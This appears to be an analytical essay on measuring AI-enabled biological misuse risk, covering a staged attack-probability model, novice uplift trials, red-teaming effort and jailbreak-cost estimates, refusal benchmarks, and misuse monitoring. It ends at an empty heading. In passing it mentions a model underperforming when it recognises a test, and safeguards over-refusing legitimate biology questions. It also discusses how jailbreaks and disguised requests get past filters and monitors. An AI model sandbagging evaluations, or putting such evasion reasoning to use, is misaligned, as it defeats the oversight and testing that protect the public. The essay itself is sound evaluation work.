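P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages will complete that one. The multiplication is therefore exact even if the stages aren't independent. They usually aren't, because a team skilled enough to get through one technical stage is more likely to get through the next.

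Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 0.2 chance of completing the planning stage of an attack, which mostly requires information, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing everything after it. The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.0001, or 2 in 100,000. If a model that is very good at answering planning questions raises the chance of completing the planning stage to 0.9, the chance of success becomes 9 in 100,000. The attack is now 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

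If ten such novices tried each year and a successful attack killed 10,000 people, the model would raise expected deaths from 2 to 9 a year. That more than quadruples the risk, even though a novice with the model would still almost certainly fail. If the model also doubled the chance of completing the later stages, expected deaths would reach 18 a year, and if its release also doubled the number of attempts, they would reach 36.

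The example also shows why progress at one stage eventually stops mattering. No probability can exceed 1, so even perfect help with planning could multiply this novice's chance of success by at most five. Once models are close to that limit, higher scores on planning questions are of very little use for estimating the risk, which then depends on whether AI helps with the remaining stages.

Simple multiplication can underestimate the danger when a stage can be completed in several ways. If any route will do, the chance of completing the stage is:

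p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

where each r is the chance that one route works. Three routes with a 10% chance each give about 27%, whereas an analyst who considered only one of them would use 10%. But the formula assumes that the attacker can try every route and that the routes fail independently. Somebody without basic laboratory skills might fail at all three for the same reason, so the right figure is probably somewhere between 10% and 27%. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to obtaining materials and to delivery, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about how far the routes really are substitutes.

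In the model, difficult physical stages keep P low however well an AI answers questions. This is the model's most reassuring feature, but the paper treats it as a temporary assumption that needs continued checking. Laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools could turn some physical obstacles into informational ones, and AI would then help with several stages at once.

### Why biology has no agreed figure

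Anterola and colleagues wanted to derive a numerical threshold for each type of risk, the minimum level of danger at which every developer would have to add protections. They proposed one for cyberattacks, based on records of real incidents and tests in which models attack practice networks. For biology, they concluded that the evidence is too limited to derive one.

Nobody can observe any of the three quantities. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has watched an attacker go through the whole chain, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of completing each stage, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of biological harm, and its figure must depend heavily on this kind of judgement.

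The paper also looked for a test that could stand in for P. The test would have to cover the whole chain, be accepted across the field, and leave room for models to improve. No test it found meets all three requirements. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but other groups can't repeat them. In these trials, scores on written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and the results were published without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model that recognises it is being tested might also perform below its ability.

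They do describe what a future floor could look like. Experts would estimate the uplift in success at each stage and state how uncertain they are. A computer would then combine the estimates many thousands of times, drawing different values each time. The floor would apply if, for example, the overall chance of success at least doubled in the worst tenth of the simulations, provided the gains came from the difficult physical stages. The rule is cautious, since a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would trigger it. But nobody has yet collected the estimates it needs.

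### What novices have achieved with AI

Without data on attacks, researchers test whether models can provide useful knowledge and whether people do better with their help. The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

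The experts' average is low partly because the marking gives no partial credit. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person must pick exactly the correct ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Scores can also be hard to compare between reports. Hindustan Times says the test has 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* says it has 279 and uses only the 107 that don't need images.

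*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can use this knowledge. In the study, 57 people with little or no biology experience worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several mid-2025 models and others with the internet only. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI.

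The headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", a figure repeated in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase, which is still a large uplift in task success. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so people with more practice at using AI might have gained more.

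AI gave no benefit on one set of tasks. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for those tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the searching that AI would have helped with. If they are right, the uplift from AI depends on how hard the information is to find without it.

The evidence from real laboratories is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The AI companies' safety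 classifiers were off, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring the models before safeguards.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI either hindering people or helping them considerably. The organisers had planned for much higher completion rates. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

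| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All eight sets, adjusted | about 5% | just over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, though they didn't finish more often. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

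If AI made each of five stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain would be more than five times as likely to succeed. But the same statistical model estimated that AI made completing the core sequence only about 1.3 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35), so the trial shows no sign of gains compounding across stages. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

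### Is hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

The two studies may differ because a lack of information was never the main obstacle. A novice with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells look unhealthy. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see a technique and not just read about it. If attackers are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, P stays low even when models know more virology than virologists do.

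SecureBio's researchers think this is far too comforting. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish basic manual skills, which they say a person can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, and they point to the many students and amateurs who have acquired them. The laboratory trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard. But more than nine in ten people in both groups had not completed the core sequence after eight weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few weeks of practice is enough.

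In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue instead that the AI models gave bad advice. Working with RAND, they reexamined the chat transcripts and notebooks from one of the core tasks. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate for the practical work was 41%, compared with 21% among the 56.

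This is good reason to think hands-on skill explains less of the failure than it first appeared to. Skill still matters, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 were also probably more capable than the rest of the group, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to their 41% success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could show a larger uplift in task success. That seems plausible, but current models are still weak at laboratory judgement.

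Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (*LabBench*, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. The benchmark is small, was made by the company itself and allowed one attempt per task, and choosing experiments in drug research is harder than following a known procedure. Still, the results suggest that a model can be excellent at troubleshooting questions and poor at deciding what to do next.

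Only a new laboratory trial could settle how much 2026 models would help novices, and as of early November 2026 nobody appears to have published one. Until somebody does, a developer can't use the 2025 trial to show that its latest model would give novices little help.

Even a large uplift in task success wouldn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. This forecast is also a matter of opinion, but it fits the chain model, in which laboratory work is only part of an attack.

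### Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Developers also need a rule for turning uncertain results into a decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing that rule before the study begins. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional attacks. Some used a model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

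Under the framework, a model provides material uplift in plan quality if the improvement in at least one score is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and is at least 10% of the length of the scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Separate criteria cover whether the model gives expert-level instruction and whether the plans seem likely enough to work.

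The tested model showed no material uplift in biology, although experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. It crossed the threshold only for radiological weapons, and Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test until the model no longer crossed it. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions of what would happen.

Setting the rule in advance stops a developer from moving the threshold after seeing the results. But the 5% test limits only false alarms, where a useless model appears to help, so it doesn't make a developer's answer 95% certain. The test can still miss a real uplift, which is the more dangerous error for a decision about safeguards, and requiring a significant result in two separate comparisons makes that error more likely.

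The required minimum increase of ten percentage points can also exclude a large relative change. If a model raised the rated chance of mass casualties from 0.5% to 5%, the chance would be ten times as high, but the increase would be only 4.5 points. Another score might still catch the change.

A more cautious rule would require evidence that rules out an unacceptable uplift. The laboratory trial estimated an uplift of 1.4 times per task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a developer's threshold is a doubling of task success. The uplift isn't statistically significant, but the range extends well past a doubling, so the developer can't rule one out and would have to treat the threshold as possibly crossed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. To justify weaker safeguards, the developer would need a larger trial whose whole range fell below the threshold.

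## Measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards

To estimate a model's risk, a developer has to know how much harm the model could do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to get past. Developers can't observe real attackers before a release, so they pay people to act as attackers or run large numbers of automated attacks. The results are given in hours, dollars or percentages, all of which are easy to misread.

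### What an effort claim has to state

Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that researchers at Cisco, a network technology company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. This figure alone doesn't show that getting past them is easy, because the article leaves out how many conversations failed before one worked, how skilled the researchers were, which questions they asked, and whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

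A complete claim includes who the attacker is (their skill, budget and access to the model), which requests they made, what counted as success, how much effort they spent, and whether the final figure is an average, a minimum or a bound. A bound is a limit, such as "at least 100 hours", that testers can give even if they never succeeded.

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards take 40 hours to defeat. If four testers needed 10, 20, 50 and 80 hours, the average is 40, but the best tester needed only 10, and the best attacker is the one to worry about. If a fifth tester gave up after 200 hours and the developer left her out, the average is too low. The 40 hours might have produced one answer or a universal jailbreak, and success might mean a vague outline or detailed instructions. If the developer exempted its testers from account bans, they could also learn from mistakes that would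 have got a real attacker banned.

### Hours of red-teaming

Red-team hours are the most natural unit of effort, and the best-known results come from Anthropic's classifier programmes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the company's filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer all ten questions on a forbidden list, but nobody found one.

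That is decent evidence, but 3,000 hours divided among 183 people is only about 16 hours each. One expert working on the problem full time for a month would spend ten times as long as the average participant, and could build on their own earlier findings.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. About 340 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. A later version did better in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

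The UK AI Security Institute uses its own specialists to attack models, so the times it measures are closer to what a skilled attacker would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had risen from minutes to several hours. This is about a 40-fold increase, though several hours is still less than a working day.

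The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That time can't be assumed to hold for biology, because a developer may protect the two subjects with different filters. It also can't be compared directly with the seven universal attacks the institute found on ChatGPT agent, since a count of attacks doesn't show how long each one took.

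### Dollars per universal jailbreak

Automated testing lets researchers put a price on an attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. They tested models against what they call the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which they based on widely accessible attacks and on defences that other developers already use. A model meets the standard if common, publicly known kinds of attack can't reliably get it to give operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

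To test this, the team broke known attacks down into 67 building blocks and recombined them. A computer put together 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, it first ran each attack on a few requests and dropped the attacks that did badly. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

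| Model | Found by random search (1,000 tries) | Found with expert guidance (500 tries) | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Biology, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | None found |

The biology results are very different from the totals. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that did badly in the other areas. Expert guidance found ten on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. So the $58 is the price of a jailbreak that works in at least one of the five areas, and for Grok 4.5 biology was not one of the areas where a jailbreak worked.

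FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), doesn't make this distinction. It says that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". A reader would take this to include reliable help with biological weapons, which the technical report doesn't support.

A zero in biology is also weaker evidence than a zero in cyber. Timm and colleagues graded answers automatically, then had people check a sample, and found that the grader had missed 20 of 60 genuine successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did clear the bar. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect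 comparisons between models, which seems fair, but they still matter when comparing biology with cyber.

Even for the same model and subject, the price of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. The announcement gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, which appears to be the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to confirm that it works reliably. The technical report estimates that this would cost $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and then confirms the promising ones, and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full.

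None of these estimates includes the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and the ranking stayed the same when they varied their assumptions.

The standard is deliberately low. It covers only a list of common attacks, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to others. A model that fails has a weakness that other companies already know how to fix. The standard also doesn't penalize refusing too much, so a model that refused to discuss biology at all would pass easily. Claude Fable 5 blocked all the test requests when the team sent them without any attack. Anthropic greatly loosened Fable's biology filters in August 2026, a few weeks after the test, so someone would have to repeat the test to know whether the result still holds.

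### What it means to find nothing

For the best-protected models, the main result is a zero, and a zero needs some statistics to interpret. Suppose each try has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak and the tries are independent. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

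With 1,000 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 failures in a row would be unlikely. Similarly, no success in 3,000 hours of red-teaming suggests a rate of at most about one success per 1,000 hours, provided the hours are all alike.

FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a rate below 0.3% could still leave around 300,000 working jailbreaks in that collection alone.

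Timm and colleagues convert the bound into a dollar cost. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, and they calculate that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,200. They describe this, with 95% confidence, as the least an attacker would have to spend. That is too strong, because the calculation puts a minimum only on the average cost. If the rate were exactly 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost.

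A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks chosen the same way as those in the test, and real attackers don't choose at random. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, so a bound calculated from random tries could be off by a factor of ten or more for a skilled attacker.

The expert's 500 attempts on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also failed. If the attempts were independent, this would put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate of expert attempts. But one person chose all 500 and kept reusing the same building blocks. If those blocks don't work on a model, hundreds of attempts fail together, so the 500 failures are much weaker evidence than 500 independent ones would be. Another expert might also know techniques that this one doesn't.

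Attackers can also learn from their failures, though the formula assumes they don't. If a lock has three dials of ten digits each, a random guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance of opening it. But if the lock clicks whenever a dial is right, someone can solve one dial at a time and open it in at most 30 tries.

FAR.AI left such adaptive attacks out of the test because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models that got zeros.

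Even professional testers can conclude too early that an attack won't work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, the team combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. The team was testing whether outsiders could take control of the agent, not whether it could be misused for biological harm, but testers could make the same mistake with a jailbreak.

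Finally, even if each try has a low chance of getting past the safeguards, someone in a large group may still succeed. If the chance per try is 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 people make ten tries each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 63%. If that person posts the method online, the other 999 can use it without having to find one themselves.

### Refusal rates and the cost to legitimate biology

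It is much cheaper to ask a model a fixed list of questions and count how many it refuses. SecureBio's benchmark for this is Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, who had 15 specialists write 542 questions and sort them into three sets by risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 questions on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to answer for any ordinary user.
- Biomedical DURC has 149 questions on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that somebody could misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.
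- Related Biology has 144 harmless questions, many of them deliberately close to a dangerous subject. Models should always answer these.

The researchers asked 52 models each question ten times. On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest refusal rate among open-weight models was 47%.

Combining the two sets makes middling scores hard to interpret. A model that refused all of the most dangerous questions and answered all of the dual-use ones would score 63%. A far worse model, which refused every dual-use question but answered 149 of the 249 most dangerous ones, would get the same score. Models with high scores can also have gaps. The four most cautious models all did badly on one theme, which the researchers keep secret for safety reasons, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

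BioTIER doesn't include any jailbreaks, so its refusal rate only shows how a model responds to an attacker who makes no effort to get past the safeguards. BioTIER also doesn't check whether the answers are accurate or useful. These limits help explain why its results can seem to disagree with other tests. On 2 July 2026, GPT-5.5 refused only 52% of BioTIER's restricted questions, but FAR.AI tested the model in the same week and found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI had tried to pick requests with no plausible innocent use, and a model can answer many borderline questions while still having strong safeguards on the most dangerous ones.

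The scores also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues had first tested four leading models only weeks earlier. By July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed the same. The model names were the same as before, so a customer would have had no obvious sign that the safeguards had changed.

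BioTIER is particularly useful because its third set measures how often cautious models refuse harmless questions. Most models answered more than 98% of these questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious, answered only 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that this trade-off is "real but bounded", because the wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Gemini's improvement supports this argument, because Gemini still answered almost as many harmless questions as before. But Gemini still refuses far less than the Claude models do, so its improvement doesn't show that a model can reach 95% without refusing more harmless questions.

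I would also be less reassured than SecureBio by where the mistakes fall.

Virologists and public-health staff ask the questions that fall near the boundary. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. BioTIER also counts refusals of dual-use questions as correct, so the score on harmless questions understates what a scientist without verified access loses.

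Developers often report much lower refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that 0.05% of ordinary traffic is refused, or one request in 2,000. But very little ordinary traffic is about biology. If one request in 1,000 came from a biologist and all the refusals fell on biologists, the filters would block half of their requests. BioTIER overstates the burden on biologists because it contains far more borderline questions than a typical biologist would ask. A developer that wants to show its filters are tolerable should report the share of real biology requests the filters block.

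### Is effort a good criterion for release?

Effort is a useful measure mainly because a developer can measure it before release, unlike the probability of an attack. Testers can repeat the measurement on each new version, and outsiders can check it. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Wall Street Journal that no model is completely safe from a sufficiently persistent user. If she is right, a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would forbid every release, while a rule that set a minimum effort for jailbreaks would be more realistic.

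The main objection to measuring effort is that attackers can copy each other. If an expert needs 300 hours to find a jailbreak and five minutes to post it, the next attacker needs only five minutes. The average effort across attackers is then a poor measure of safety, which depends on how soon the first person succeeds and what that person does next.

When a jailbreak is posted in public, the developer can see it too and repair the weakness. FAR.AI's experience partly supports this. Its team expected companies to have blocked the exact versions of public attacks, so it adapted them instead of copying them. The adapted versions often worked, so a repair can stop the published method and leave the idea behind it usable. Developers are also much less likely to notice a method that a small group shares privately. Bounties help by giving people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them instead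 of passing them on, but they won't tempt somebody who wants to build a weapon.

The effort required might also fail to deter the people safeguards are meant to stop. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory is unlikely to give up over seven hours of work or a $14,000 bill. The best counterargument is that those figures come from experts with good tools, and a novice might need far longer or never succeed. That is plausible, but it remains a guess until somebody tests novices. A developer whose threat model is about novices should measure how well they get past the safeguards, both alone and with methods they can find online. To estimate the risk, it would also need a curve relating effort to the number of requests answered.

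Strong safeguards on one product can't raise the effort needed to get information that a less protected model provides. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted questions without a jailbreak.

These objections are good reasons not to use effort alone. Developers still need to measure it, because a developer that can't show its safeguards are hard to defeat has to rely entirely on catching misuse afterwards.

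### The UK principles for testing safeguards

Governments have lacked a settled way to raise doubts about a company's safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that when Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials who feared that people could get around its safeguards raised their concerns informally.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a more orderly process in five steps. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers off the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.

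Next, the developer gathers evidence, such as red-team results and tests on fixed question sets. The institute recommends having outsiders collect some of this evidence or assess it. The developer also plans regular retesting, since new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify concluding that the safeguards meet the requirements and will keep meeting them. The institute suggests showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without sensitive details.

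Writing the requirement first is the most valuable part, for the same reason that it helps to fix the rule for a capability test in advance. But the requirement has to be worded so that testing can show whether a model meets it. The institute's example for cyberattacks is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry them out with the model. If this is taken literally, a single jailbreak would violate the requirement, and no amount of testing could show that a model meets it.

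A requirement about effort is easier to test. For biology, the requirement might be that five experienced red-teamers with ordinary accounts, working for 200 hours each, can't find a method that gets usable answers to three-quarters of an agreed list of requests. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses an example safety case to link evaluations like this to a decision. The principles themselves don't set a number of hours, so a developer could follow all five steps and still choose a requirement that is too easy to meet.

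*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) aims to make such choices comparable between companies. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers would also report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model was afterwards, since a jailbreak that makes the model less competent is less dangerous.

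They also recommend a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have strict filters on one platform and looser ones on another. An attacker will look for the version with the loosest filters, so a developer that tests only the strictest one will overestimate the effort an attack requires.

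## Detecting misuse and repairing safeguards after release

According to *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI thinks detection and intervention are feasible because an attacker would probably need a model's help for weeks or months. Feasibility is a weak claim, though, and a developer that relies on catching attackers also has to show how likely it is to notice one, how many answers the attacker would get first, and how quickly it could then act.

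### Catching a person and catching a jailbreak

Developers have to look for both people who misuse the model and new ways past its safeguards, known as jailbreaks. Finding a misuser doesn't always reveal how they got past the safeguards, and banning them leaves the jailbreak working for anyone else who knows it. Blocking a jailbreak doesn't identify the people who have already used it.

Developers usually support a claim that they catch people misusing a model by testing their monitor on a set of harmful and harmless conversations. A developer could run a more realistic test by giving paid testers ordinary accounts and having them behave like attackers for several weeks, without warning the staff who investigate misuse. It could then report how many testers it caught and how much help each one got before being caught. The number of banned accounts is poor evidence because it rises both when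 the monitor improves and when more people misuse the model.

To support a claim about noticing new jailbreaks, a developer needs a separate record of how long each known jailbreak worked before the developer learned of it. Outsiders often find these jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards within days of its release. Anthropic then invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

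If nobody reports a biology jailbreak, the developer has to rely on its monitor to detect it, and a method that gets past the filters may well get past the monitor too.

### What a detection rate says about a person

The scores given earlier for ChatGPT agent, 84% for its monitor and 88% for its refusal training, came from deliberately difficult test sets. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that on another set the refusal training prevented bad outputs for 97% of inputs. It calls the two safeguards moderately robust but warns that sophisticated users may get past them more often than the test prompts did.

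Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. With the filters on, 4.4% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

Later announcements have been less informative. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall approach to safeguards as similar to that of earlier models in the series. But a similar approach doesn't guarantee a similar detection rate, because attackers learn and a more capable model may attract different attackers.

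Even a good detection rate for requests can be misleading about people. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 20 of them. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it catches at least one request is:

1 − (1 − 0.9)²⁰

If a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, independent of the others, an attacker who makes 20 requests has a one in 100 billion billion chance of escaping detection. But the monitor might score 90% because it catches everyone who asks plainly and always misses the one person in ten who uses a particular disguise. If that disguise works every time, the monitor will miss 10% of attackers, whether they make 20 requests or 2,000.

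The truth is probably somewhere in between. If each disguised request still has a 10% chance of detection, the monitor will catch about 88% of disguised attackers within 20 requests, rather than none. Such an attacker would still get nine answers, on average, before the first detection, and whether those answers matter depends on what they contain.

The developer can't tell from a test set of unrelated prompts which of these cases is closest to reality. It would need to collect a long sequence of requests from each tester and report how the share of testers caught rises with the number of requests.

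The calculation also assumes that the developer knows which requests come from the same person, but an attacker can use several accounts, and several people can share one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* acknowledges that some attacks can be detected only by analyzing many requests together. A monitor that classifies each request separately may miss a dangerous project made up of harmless-looking questions, even if it classifies each one correctly.

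### False alarms and what follows a flag

Malicious users are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are malicious, and that its monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everybody else. The monitor will flag 90 malicious people and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged person in 1,100 is malicious.

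If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the work would take about 16,700 hours. Eight or nine full-time staff could do that in a year, but if the monitor produced that many flags every month, the developer would need about 100. A second automated check could reduce the load. If it kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 99% of the false ones, it would leave 81 malicious people and 1,000 innocent ones, so about one in 13 of the remaining flags would be real. The second check would wrongly dismiss nine malicious people, and the monitor would already have missed ten.

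Developers often report false alarms per request, so their figures can't be compared directly with this example. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic has reported, someone who made 1,000 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors fell at random, but biologists probably get far more of them than other users do.

Developers can accept more false alarms when the consequence is mild. If Fable 5 wrongly blocks a biology question, the user still gets an answer from Claude Opus 5. Banning an innocent scientist does more harm, and reporting one to the authorities could end a career, so those steps require much stronger evidence.

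Human reviewers can investigate suspected misuse. For Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic doesn't let staff read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, for example when automated systems flag possible harm, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models. After an investigation, a developer can ban the accounts involved, use what it learned to improve its filters, and alert other companies and the authorities.

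### The five biological cases Anthropic disclosed

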